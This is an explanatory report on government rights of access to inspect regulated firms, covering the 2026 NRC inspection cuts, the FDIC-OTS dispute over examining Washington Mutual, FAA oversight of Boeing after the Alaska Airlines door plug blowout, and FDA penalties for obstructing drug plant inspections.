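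No statute or rule sets the number of resident inspectors. Section 50.70 requires a plant to provide office space for the inspectors the NRC sends, but it does not require the NRC to send any. NRC policy sets a minimum of two at operating plants, which remained in place after a large cut to inspections in 2026. At the closed Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, one or two inspectors visit once or twice a quarter, according to NEPM's *In Plymouth visit, feds field questions on Pilgrim nuclear plant inspections* (2026).

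Congress and the President both pressed for that cut. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to identify improvements to its oversight and inspection programs. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, directed the agency to revise its Reactor Oversight Process, the system for inspecting and grading operating plants, to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks.

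In February 2026 the NRC's executive director for operations sent the Commissioners *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), which proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The agency announced this 38% cut in March. Emergency preparedness would lose 56% of its inspection hours and reactor safety 30%. The plan assumed at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant because of the value of daily observation and a quick response to events.

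CNN reported before the vote that, according to officials, the cuts would not affect on-site inspectors (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The number of inspectors would stay the same, but their work would change. Under King's plan, they would spend a net 232 fewer hours on their own routine inspections. They would spend roughly 100 to 140 of those hours each year helping with engineering, security and other inspections that regional specialists used to handle. The rest would be spare capacity for problems elsewhere in the program.

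The staff had reasonable evidence that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to serious reactor damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency reactor shutdowns are about half as frequent as before, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015, although the NRC's changes to the security thresholds explain some of that drop. For 2025, NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top performance category.

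But the plants achieved this record while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year or more, so the figures cannot show whether the record will last at 1,245 hours. King acknowledged that nobody can calculate the right number of hours from these trends, and he listed among the drawbacks that the NRC might miss hidden faults or notice declining performance late. Crowell, one of the five Commissioners, pointed out in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that routine hours peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The cut from that peak is close to half.

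The Commission approved the plan on March 25 with changes, which Herrera (2026) recorded in *Staff Requirements*. The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The Commission kept it, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. It also set a new 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years, although the staff had proposed one every year. This averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old program. Crowell had voted for the plan on the understanding that the engineering inspection would stay annual until the NRC had reviewed how well it worked.

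In April the Commission approved a similar change to security inspections, which the NRC expects to need about half the previous resources.

The public will also learn less about what residents find. Until now, an inspector could record a green finding for a weakness that might cause trouble later. Under the new criteria, a fault generally must have had an actual effect, such as disabling a safety system, before it counts as more than minor and goes into a public inspection report. The owner must still fix minor faults, but some will appear only in the plant's internal records. Inconsistent grading had been a problem for years, and King expected the change to reduce it. The change will also make the number of findings a poor measure of whether the inspection cuts have done harm, since the number should fall either way.

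### Where residents may not be needed

The promise of two residents covers only the large reactors now in service. King left open whether the NRC will station inspectors at the next generation of reactors at all. Some of these designs are much smaller, so two full-time inspectors could be hard to justify at a site with one small unit. The NRC could therefore reduce resident coverage without removing anyone from an existing plant.

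The Commission has also told NRC staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing", in the words of Herrera's memorandum. An NRC spokesman told the Pilgrim meeting that the agency had 500 fewer employees than before the inauguration, NEPM reported. On September 28, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published *Nuclear Power*, which calls for the NRC to assess its workforce needs better as it prepares for a big increase in license applications. Crowell recalled that reviews of Three Mile Island had criticized the NRC for neglecting running plants because it was preoccupied with licensing new ones.

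The rules may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed amendments to several parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains the inspection rule. The proposal is more than 550 pages long, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), and the agency was still holding public meetings on it in August.

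## How do bank charters and deposit insurance let examiners in?

The agency that licenses a nuclear plant also inspects it, but two or more agencies each have the right to examine most American banks. One right comes from the charter and belongs to the government that issued it, and another comes from deposit insurance and belongs to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays insured depositors if the bank fails. The agencies holding these two rights at Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, argued about access for three years.

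### The visitor

The charter right is much older than American banking. Church superiors had a right to visit religious institutions and check how they were run, and lawyers still call a similar power over corporations "visitorial". English law let the founder of a charity see that his gift was properly used, and it made the king the visitor of all civil corporations. A visitor could inspect and control the institution at will. In the United States, the legislature that created a corporation took the king's place. Justice Antonin Scalia traced this history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association, L. L. C.* (2009).

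Visitorial power rests on the argument that a corporation exists only because a government allowed it to, so that government may check what the corporation does. In *Barlow's*, the Court required the inspector to get a warrant even though the business was a corporation, while the argument taken literally would let inspectors into every incorporated business in the country. Visitorial power matters today mainly where a statute preserves it, and banking is the clearest example.

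The examination clause that Congress wrote into the National Bank Act of 1864 gives examiners broad access and the power to question people under oath. It is now section 481 in the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*. Until 1980 the clause also required two examinations a year, though from 1956 the Comptroller of the Currency could sometimes skip one. In 1980 Congress left the frequency to the Comptroller, but a separate law now sets an annual minimum.

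Since 1933 section 481 has also covered a bank's affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it. Examiners must look at an affiliate as far as necessary to understand its dealings with the bank and how they affect the bank. The affiliate may have no federal charter to lose, so Congress put the penalty for refusal on the bank. The bank can forfeit its charter, and it faces a statutory fine of up to $5,000 a day, which was $100 until 1989. Even $5,000 is too little to trouble a large bank, and the $500 forfeit in *Colonnade* had the same weakness.

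The section also lets the Comptroller publish a bank's examination report, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank has not satisfied him within 120 days of receiving his recommendations. This penalty could hurt a bank more than the fine, because depositors who read a bad report may take their money elsewhere.

### Keeping other inspectors out

A national charter also protects the bank from other governments' inspectors. Under section 484 of the U.S. Code's banking title, *Limitation on visitorial powers*, nobody may exercise visitorial powers over a national bank except as federal law authorizes, through the courts, or on the authority of Congress. Since 1982, a small exception has let state auditors review a bank's records to check compliance with unclaimed-property laws, provided they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation and give notice.

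This benefits a bank that operates in many states. The bank accepts a very intrusive federal examiner but avoids having dozens of state examiners as well.

Wachovia, a national bank, tried to extend that benefit to its mortgage company. The company had registered with Michigan's financial regulator in 1997, which required it to pay an annual fee and open its books to state examiners. On January 1, 2003, it became a wholly owned subsidiary of the bank. Three months later it gave up its Michigan registration, arguing that only the OCC could now supervise it. Michigan replied that the company could no longer make mortgage loans there.

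The Supreme Court sided with Wachovia by five votes to three in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007, reproduced by FindLaw). The subsidiary could do only what the bank could do, and the OCC supervised the two together. The Court thought that state examinations would burden the mortgage business just as much whether the bank ran it as a department or as a separate company. A change of ownership had therefore been enough to remove a state's right to inspect. Congress reversed this result for subsidiaries in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, but the bank itself kept its protection from state examinations.

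*Cuomo* concerned a different kind of state official. In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wrote to several national banks asking for non-public information about their lending, to find out whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. He described the request as "in lieu of subpoena". The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him, relying on an OCC regulation that barred states from examining national banks, demanding their records or "prosecuting enforcement actions" against them.

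The Court voted five to four to reject the ban on enforcement actions. It held that supervising a corporation and enforcing the law are different powers, and that the National Bank Act reserves only supervision to the federal government. A state that sues a bank must file a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss, and a judge can stop it from searching the bank's records indiscriminately. The Court pointed out that a visitor, or supervisor, faces none of these limits and can inspect the books at any time without giving a reason.

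New York could therefore sue the banks or get a search warrant by showing probable cause, but its attorney general could not subpoena them on his own authority, because such a subpoena was too close to a visitor's power to demand a bank's books.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, argued that the king's visitation of civil corporations had included making them obey the general law, so the OCC's broader reading was reasonable. Scalia accepted that a visitor can compel a bank to obey the law, but pointed out that not every attempt to do so is visitation. A court that orders a bank to pay an overdue debt, for example, is not supervising the bank. This seems the better argument, since the OCC's reading would have left states with valid laws they could not enforce. Congress wrote the decision's main result into the Dodd-Frank Act.

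### Deposit insurance as a second way in

The FDIC does not charter banks, but it is the main federal supervisor of many state-chartered banks. Section 1820(b)(3) of the federal banking laws also lets it make a special examination of any insured bank when its board decides that one is needed to determine the bank's condition for insurance purposes. When another agency is the bank's main federal supervisor, this is called a backup examination, and the statute does not require that agency's permission.

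The FDIC can also terminate a bank's insurance under section 1818(a) for unsafe or unsound practices, an unsafe or unsound condition, or a violation of a law, an order or a written agreement. It must first notify the bank's other supervisor to try to get the problem corrected, and the bank can have a hearing. If the FDIC goes ahead, the bank has to tell its depositors. Existing insured deposits stay covered for six months to two years, but new deposits are not insured.

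Few banks could survive losing deposit insurance. A bank makes loans that last for years and funds them partly with money that customers can withdraw today. Without insurance, depositors have good reason to leave, and the bank would have to sell loans quickly or find much more expensive funding. Even with insurance, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in net deposits in eight days in September 2008.

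A state bank that loses its insurance could keep its charter, but the charter would be worth very little. When a national bank in the Federal Reserve System loses its insurance, the law requires the Comptroller to appoint the FDIC as receiver.

Deposit insurance is in effect a second license for nearly any firm that wants to take deposits from the public. But terminating it is far too severe a penalty for a dispute over which files an examiner may read.

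### Examiners who stay all year

Supervisors examine the largest banks continuously. They assign each bank a team under an examiner-in-charge, who plans a year of separate reviews. The team might review mortgage lending in the spring and computer security in the summer, then combine the results into a report and a rating. It usually has desks at the bank and access to some of its computer systems. Its members read board papers, internal audits and risk reports, and regularly meet managers.

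The CAMELS rating is named for its six parts: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners also give an overall score from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one in extreme difficulty.

Washington Mutual's main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau for savings institutions. In 2007, the OTS moved from annual examinations of the bank to continuous supervision. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), OTS staff spent 17,825 hours on the examination that began in March 2003 and 31,521 on the one that began in January 2007. The second figure is more than 15 times the hours the NRC used to spend on a year of routine inspection at a typical nuclear site. But the bank was very large, with more than $300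 billion in assets, so the comparison is weak evidence of which regulator was more thorough.

The FDIC had far fewer people there. In 2002 it began assigning one full-time examiner to each of the eight largest insured institutions, including Washington Mutual.

### Secrecy and legal privilege

A bank that shows its examiners everything has reason to worry about who else will see it. Two sets of rules deal with this.

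Examination reports, ratings and related letters are confidential supervisory information. The agencies treat this material as their own property even when the bank holds a copy, so a bank cannot normally publish its own rating. Outsiders who want the material have to ask the agency and may have to go to court. The secrecy helps examiners write frankly and avoids starting a run on a bank that could still recover, but it also leaves depositors and investors unsure what examiners have concluded. In 2008 the press reported that federal regulators were taking enforcement action against Washington Mutual. The Office of Thrift Supervision was considering informal action but had not disclosed this.

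A client can normally keep a lawyer's advice out of court, but may lose that privilege by showing the advice to someone else. A bank that gave examiners its lawyers' assessment of a bad loan program could therefore have had to give it to customers who were suing over the same loans. Congress addressed this in 2006 in section 1828(x), under which a bank that gives information to a banking agency during supervision does not waive its privilege against anyone other than that agency.

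The section does not settle whether an examiner can demand privileged papers. The banking agencies have long maintained that examiners can, but many banks' lawyers disagree.

It also protects only material given to the types of agency it names. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, it was not on the list, and banks worried that sharing privileged papers with it would waive their privilege. Congress added the bureau in December 2012. Anyone creating a new inspectorate could avoid that delay by including the protection in the original statute.

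### Washington Mutual

In 2005 Washington Mutual's managers decided to shift from fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans that promised higher profits. Borrowers stated their income without providing proof on many of these loans, including about 90% of the bank's home equity loans, 73% of the mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, and half of its subprime loans.

In 2008 the FDIC estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund.

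The FDIC had also just lost its easiest way of seeing what was happening at Washington Mutual. Until 2005 it was the main federal supervisor of a smaller bank that Washington Mutual's parent company owned, and OTS routinely used FDIC examiners to help with its own work. After the parent merged the smaller bank into Washington Mutual, the FDIC had to invoke its backup power to bring in anyone beyond its one dedicated examiner.

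A January 2002 agreement among the banking agencies governed these requests. To spare banks duplicate examinations, it required the FDIC to rely as far as possible on the main supervisor's work. To send its own examiners, the FDIC had to ask OTS in writing and show that the bank was in trouble. An overall rating of 3 or worse, or inadequate capital, was enough. Otherwise the FDIC had to show material deterioration or another adverse development that might soon make the bank a troubled one. OTS decided whether the request met the test.

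OTS also set the rating, and it gave Washington Mutual a 2 every year from 2001 to 2007. The FDIC therefore could not examine the bank without evidence of high risk, which it needed an examination to find. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called this logic circular. The FDIC had accepted this test by agreement, although section 1820(b)(3) does not contain it.

The FDIC asked OTS for access to Washington Mutual every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 OTS agreed but would not let the FDIC review the subprime lending of Long Beach Mortgage, because Long Beach belonged to the bank's parent company, not the bank.

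In January 2006 an OTS official summed up the agency's position in an email: "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." The email appears in the exhibit list for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). That September OTS refused the FDIC's request. Its regional director wrote that the FDIC had expressed no disagreement with OTS's findings, that OTS already planned to review the areas the FDIC was interested in, and that it would share the results. The FDIC's regional director agreed that there was no disagreement but replied that the 2002 agreement did not require the agencies to disagree.

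The dispute reached both agencies' headquarters. About two months after the refusal, OTS partly relented. It let the FDIC's dedicated examiner work at the bank while the OTS team was there, but he had to send every request for information through the OTS examiner-in-charge.

In 2007 OTS let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read the home loan files. It considered reading them to be examination, which was its own job, rather than assessment of insurance risk. This was probably the most damaging restriction, because the loans were still performing and the bank's accounts looked healthy. The files were the obvious place to check whether borrowers had proved they could pay, and the FDIC suspected that OTS had not read enough of them.

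In 2008 OTS granted access again but complained that nine FDIC examiners was a lot. By August an OTS official was telling the FDIC that it "has no role" until OTS ruled on the bank's solvency, according to exhibits listed by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

By then the agencies were also arguing about the rating. OTS had lowered it to 3 in February, but the FDIC wanted a 4 and thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. On September 18 they agreed on a 4. OTS closed the bank a week later, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion, at no loss to the insurance fund.

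The FDIC could have tried to take enforcement action itself, but it would normally have had to send OTS a formal recommendation, wait up to 60 days, and then ask its own board to act. The director of OTS sat on that board. A faster procedure for emergencies also needed the board's approval. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to persuade OTS to change the rating.

Better access may not have saved the bank. OTS had full access, and its examiners recorded 545 findings in 193 memoranda between 2003 and 2008, many about careless lending. Yet it took no enforcement action over the bank's safety and soundness until 2008. FDIC examiners also knew about the risky lending, but until 2008 they agreed that a 2 was the right rating because the loans were still performing. The inspectors general also noted that what the FDIC learned through its backup requests did not lead it to challenge the rating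 before mid-2008.

The dispute between the FDIC and OTS over Washington Mutual is evidence of how a right of access can fail. The FDIC had a broad statutory right, and the inspectors general do not report that the bank itself refused to admit anyone. The refusals came from OTS, so the penalties for banks that refuse examiners did not help. OTS had reasons to resist, since its examiners saw the FDIC's requests as a slight on their competence and the bank paid 12 to 15% of the assessments that funded OTS. An agency that needs to check another agency's work should have a right of access that depends on something the other agency does not control, such as the size of the bank.

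### The 2010 agreement

The inspectors general recommended something close to this. They thought the FDIC should have access to any insured institution with $10 billion or more in assets, without having to prove a particular level of risk. The FDIC was already negotiating better access to the eight most important institutions, but the inspectors general considered that too narrow. The eight did not include IndyMac, a lender whose failure in July 2008 used up 24% of the insurance fund.

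On July 9, 2010, Thompson, Murton and Glassman (2010) put a new agreement between the four banking agencies to the FDIC's board in *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations*. Three days later, the FDIC (2010) announced that the board had approved it. American Banker's *FDIC Board Beefs Up Exam Powers* reported that the vote was unanimous and that the agreement was meant to help the FDIC get information from other regulators and conduct special examinations of large and risky institutions.

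Comptroller John Dugan, who sat on the board, supported the agreement but cautioned that nothing should undermine the main supervisor's responsibility and accountability (Dugan 2010, *Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations*). This concern is reasonable, because two agencies examining the same loans may each assume the other will deal with a problem.

The new terms were still an agreement between the agencies, which could renegotiate them without going to Congress. Later that month the Dodd-Frank Act provided for abolishing OTS, and the OCC took over its supervision of federal savings institutions in 2011. The Comptroller still has a seat on the FDIC's board, and so can still vote on whether the FDIC should conduct a backup examination that would check the OCC's work.

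### What has changed since 2025

Since 2025 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve have narrowed what their examiners look for, but their basic rights of access remain in place. That year all three moved to stop examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will cost a bank business. Critics had argued that examiners used reputation risk to push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers.

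Effective January 2026, the OCC removed fixed examination requirements for community banks that came only from its own policy. Comptroller Gould's limits on the days examiners spend at banks and the August 2026 rule on matters requiring attention also ease supervision. In 2025, the FDIC set out to cut its workforce by about a fifth.

The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, as well as state banks that join its system. In November 2025 it published a statement of operating principles under which its supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

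Under two of the Federal Reserve's principles, its examiners should rely as far as possible on examinations by a bank's main supervisor, and should generally accept internal auditors' conclusion that the bank has fixed a problem if those auditors have a satisfactory rating. Both principles save effort and spare banks duplicate requests. But the 2002 agreement also called for the FDIC to rely on the main supervisor, and OTS relied largely on Washington Mutual's own system to track whether the bank was fixing the problems examiners had found. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concluded that OTS could have judged the bank's progress better if it had kept its own records.

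## Why did the FAA need an inspector surge at Boeing when it already had a right of access?

Unlike the FDIC, which had to ask another agency before it could examine Washington Mutual, the FAA could inspect Boeing at any time, and it carried out far more audits there than its own policy required. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight. The FAA responded by sending more inspectors to the factory that had built the plane, without any change in the law on access.

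### What the production certificate allows

Section 44704 of the federal aviation statute (reproduced on OpenJurist) requires the FAA to issue a production certificate when it finds that a manufacturer's aircraft will conform to a design the agency has already approved. The FAA must inspect an example of the aircraft when it receives the application, and it may include terms in the certificate.

The FAA's main power over existing holders is in section 44709 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*. It lets the head of the FAA reinspect a production certificate holder "at any time". Congress added these holders to the section in 2003, according to an amendment note in the Code. The section also covers changing, suspending, or revoking the certificate after a reinspection.

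Section 21.140 of the FAA's regulations requires the manufacturer to let the FAA exercise this power, and extends it to suppliers' factories. The only limit is that an inspection or test must be "necessary to determine compliance" with the FAA's rules, so inspectors don't have to come during business hours or give notice. But the section doesn't require the manufacturer to provide an office, as the NRC's rule does, or to give inspectors the same access as employees.

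Congress requires the FAA to use its access. Under Section 44713 of the U.S. Code, the agency must employ inspectors to inspect aircraft during manufacture, but the law does not set the number of inspectors or how often they must visit.

The FAA meets this duty mainly through audits, which check that a manufacturer's procedures are approved and that it continues to follow them. An inspector can do much of that work by comparing documents, without spending long on the factory floor.

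### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA can manage with few inspectors partly because it authorizes manufacturers' employees to make official findings on its behalf. It set up the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2009 to standardize its oversight and reduce its workload, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

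At Boeing, the FAA has delegated inspections, engineering decisions on parts that depart from the approved design, and the issuing of airworthiness certificates, which each individual aircraft needs before an airline can fly it.

These employees know the aircraft well, but they work for a company that wants to deliver it. When they did the final inspections, Boeing could present a plane at any time, which could leave them too little time to inspect it properly. FAA managers told DOT OIG that employees were most likely to face pressure at this stage, because the certificate is the last step before delivery.

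The FAA was slow to deal with complaints about such pressure. DOT OIG reviewed 34 allegations that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average.

By then the FAA had taken back part of the work. It reserved the right to issue airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX in November 2019, after two crashes, and for every 787 in February 2022, after repeated delivery delays. FAA employees now had to examine the finished planes themselves.

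In August 2023, FAA managers asked to return this authority to Boeing. The official who drafted the request thought quality had steadily improved, but DOT OIG analyzed that official's own 737 data and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections. The agency also could not produce any criteria for deciding when Boeing should get the authority back.

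### The door plug

Senior FAA officials had not yet approved the request on January 5, 2024, when Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft, a 737-9 MAX, was climbing through about 14,800 feet when it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening in the fuselage. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed about 14 minutes later.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (June 2025), traces the accident to work at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The four bolts that should have stopped the plug from moving upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

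In September 2023, Boeing staff had opened the plug so that workers from Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, could replace five faulty rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for a quality inspection. Nobody created one, so no Boeing quality inspector checked the plug after workers closed it.

The only member of the door team who had experience opening a plug was on leave that day and the next. None of the staff the NTSB questioned said they knew who had opened the plug.

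### The surge

The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the day after the accident. In February it added inspectors at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Wichita, Kansas, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). It also barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, and senior officials began meeting the company weekly to review its progress.

FAA staff spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. The agency said it found problems with how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes, handled and stored parts, and controlled finished products, but it did not publish the details. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit had failed seven of 13.

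The NTSB found that the FAA had 23 safety inspectors and 11 engineers to oversee all of Boeing's production when the accident aircraft was at Renton. Five of the inspectors covered the 737. After the accident, the FAA set out to hire more than 15 additional inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers. Hiring 15 would increase the number of inspectors by about two-thirds.

In June 2024 FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker admitted to a Senate committee that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and not enough on inspections.

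The surge required no new statute or rule. Section 21.140 already let inspectors into Renton, and into Wichita because Spirit was a Boeing supplier. The FAA only had to decide to send inspectors, which it could have done in 2022, and find people to send, which depends on money from Congress.

### More than 300 audits

FAA policy called for 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and the agency conducted more than 300, by DOT OIG's count. But final assembly involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787, so the inspectors' choice of processes mattered a great deal.

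FAA inspectors largely chose for themselves what to inspect. A senior FAA official told the auditors that new inspectors often had narrow experience and picked the areas they already knew. Inspectors seldom made unscheduled audits or worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some tasks, such as pressurizing aircraft, only at other times. Boeing could also reschedule a task without telling them. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the agency could not tell which processes inspectors had not examined.

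Boeing kept data showing which areas, workers and shifts at its 787 assembly plant had produced work that needed redoing. The data would have been useful to FAA inspectors when they rated the risk in each area of the plant, but they did not request it, and no FAA policy required them to. Their right to inspect the quality system would probably have covered the data.

The FAA knew even less about suppliers, and a right to enter their factories is of little use if the regulator doesn't know where they are. One senior inspector had built a spreadsheet of more than 700 companies that sold directly to Boeing, but it left out the firms that supplied those companies.

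The worst example concerned first article inspections, in which a manufacturer checks early parts from a new process to show that the process works. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete first article inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not attempt its first such inspection until the 534th section it made. The FAA manager in charge of 787 production had not known that the inspections were incomplete. Boeing later had to rework aircraft because of faulty parts from suppliers, which contributed to losses of more than $5.8 billion on the 787.

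Even when inspectors found faults, they tended to treat each one separately. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 violations involving inspection and testing over three years and classified three as systemic. One of the violations they classified as isolated involved defective work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause of faults classified as isolated.

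When Boeing did give a root cause, the FAA could be easy to satisfy. At least three times it accepted an explanation that began "[p]rogram mindset institutionalized inertia" and then approved changes to inspection procedures that did not address that mindset.

The FAA had received warnings about some of these problems long before 2024. DOT OIG reported weak oversight of suppliers in 2008, and a joint FAA and Boeing team raised it again in 2014.

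### What has changed since

The FAA agreed with all 16 of DOT OIG's recommendations, which included a structured plan for audits, better records and measurable criteria for returning delegated work to Boeing. The FAA's revised instructions for overseeing manufacturers, Order 8120.23B, cover risk within a factory as well as a manufacturer's overall risk. DOT OIG had criticized the previous version for leaving inspectors without guidance on risk within a factory.

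In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing employees to issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency to alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

This trade is reasonable if the inspectors do move to the production line, because they can see more of an aircraft before the cabin walls are in place. It would no longer be reasonable if Boeing's employees again came under pressure to approve aircraft quickly, and the FAA's record on such complaints is not encouraging.

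Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit in December 2025, taking over the Wichita fuselage plant. Much of the work that the FAA used to inspect at a supplier now takes place in Boeing's own factories. The FAA had a right of access to the plant under either owner, but Boeing can no longer blame an outside company for what inspectors find there.

### Would more inspectors have found the missing bolts?

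An FAA inspector at Boeing's Renton factory probably would not have caught the missing door plug bolts. Renton was producing at least 30 aircraft a month, and its records show workers opening or removing a door plug on only six 737s between 2022 and September 2023. The inspector would have had to pass the right aircraft during the short time the plug was open, or notice that it had been closed without its bolts. A document audit would not have helped either, because there was no record of the plug's removal.

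The FAA had taken back final inspections of the 737 MAX from Boeing. Since 2019 only FAA employees had issued the model's airworthiness certificates, so Boeing could not have delivered this aircraft without one from them. This did not prevent the accident because, by that stage, the cabin wall would normally have hidden the plug's fittings.

However, the missing record was part of a pattern, and inspectors had a much better chance of finding the pattern. Boeing's instruction on removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. The company had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years. From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA. Boeing disclosed nine itself, and FAA inspectors found the other seven.

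Some inspectors knew about this history. FAA policy called for stronger enforcement when a violation recurred, but inspectors could not easily find similar cases in the agency's case system, and the agency normally destroyed records five years after closing a case. In the year to September 2023, inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically cited the instruction on removing parts.

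The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers, and concluded that the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning contributed. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the board's June 2025 hearing that the safety problems "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA", according to California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off*.

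The objection is therefore right about the bolts, but it underestimates what more inspectors could have done. Working nights and weekends, they could have checked the records against what workers were removing. They would still have needed a way to connect one missing record with the next. Accordingly, the NTSB's recommendations on FAA oversight focus on audit planning, records and training, and include keeping old cases for longer than five years.

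A design change may protect against missing bolts better than any number of inspectors could. Boeing and Spirit have designed two extra devices to hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing, and workers cannot fit the cabin wall panels unless those devices are engaged. Lanyards will leave any removed bolts hanging in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start building the design into aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

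## How does drug law punish a plant that delays or refuses inspection?

Congress applied the main penalty for obstructing an FDA inspection to the drugs themselves, because a factory that makes ordinary drugs for American patients has no operating certificate to suspend. The factory has to register with the FDA, and many of its products need approval, but registration does not give it permission to operate. Boeing, by contrast, holds a production certificate that the FAA can suspend if the company turns inspectors away.

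### What happens to the drugs

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives FDA officers the right to enter drug plants. Section 301(f) makes it an offense to refuse them entry, and section 301(e) prohibits refusing access to records that section 704 covers. A first conviction can bring up to a year in prison.

The stronger penalty dates from July 9, 2012, when the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act became law. Section 707 added section 501(j) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 351(j), *Adulterated drugs and devices*). Under that provision, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of a plant that made, processed, packed or held it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Congress extended the provision to medical devices in 2017.

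Under section 501(j), a drug counts as adulterated if the plant that made it obstructed an inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The FDA only has to show the obstruction and does not need to find a dirty machine or a failed test. Without this provision, a plant with serious contamination might do better to keep inspectors out than to let them find it.

Once a drug is adulterated, no one, including distributors, may lawfully ship it in interstate commerce. The government can also ask a federal court to seize the stock. The owner can contest the seizure there, so a judge may have to decide whether the plant obstructed inspectors.

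The government's task is easier at the border because section 801(a)(3) lets the FDA refuse entry to a drug that merely *appears* to be adulterated, without first proving in court that it is. The importer then has to produce evidence that the drug is acceptable.

The cost of a block grows with the plant's American sales, which makes a block harder to ignore than a fixed fine. If a contract manufacturer refuses an inspection, the brands that hired it lose their supply too, even if they did nothing wrong, so they have good reason to press the plant to cooperate. AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service, called the 2012 change a "powerful bargaining tool" in *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices*.

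### Plants beyond the reach of a warrant

An American warrant has no force in China or India, and a prosecutor would struggle to bring a foreign plant manager to court. But the government can stop the plant's products at the border, as it can with foreign food.

The FDA was using this leverage before 2012. In November 2010 it created an import alert for foreign plants that refused inspection, as BioSpace's *US FDA Published Brand New Import Alert Category* (2010) reported. Under an import alert, FDA border staff may detain products from companies on the alert's "red list" without examining them.

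The FDA justified the 2010 alert indirectly, reasoning that a refusal, "combined with other evidence", made it appear that the plant operated in insanitary conditions. The alert still contained that reasoning in August 2018, when the FDA added four Chinese companies, one Indian and one South Korean to it for failing to allow inspections (Brennan, 2018, *Six Asian Firms Blocked for Refusing FDA Inspections*).

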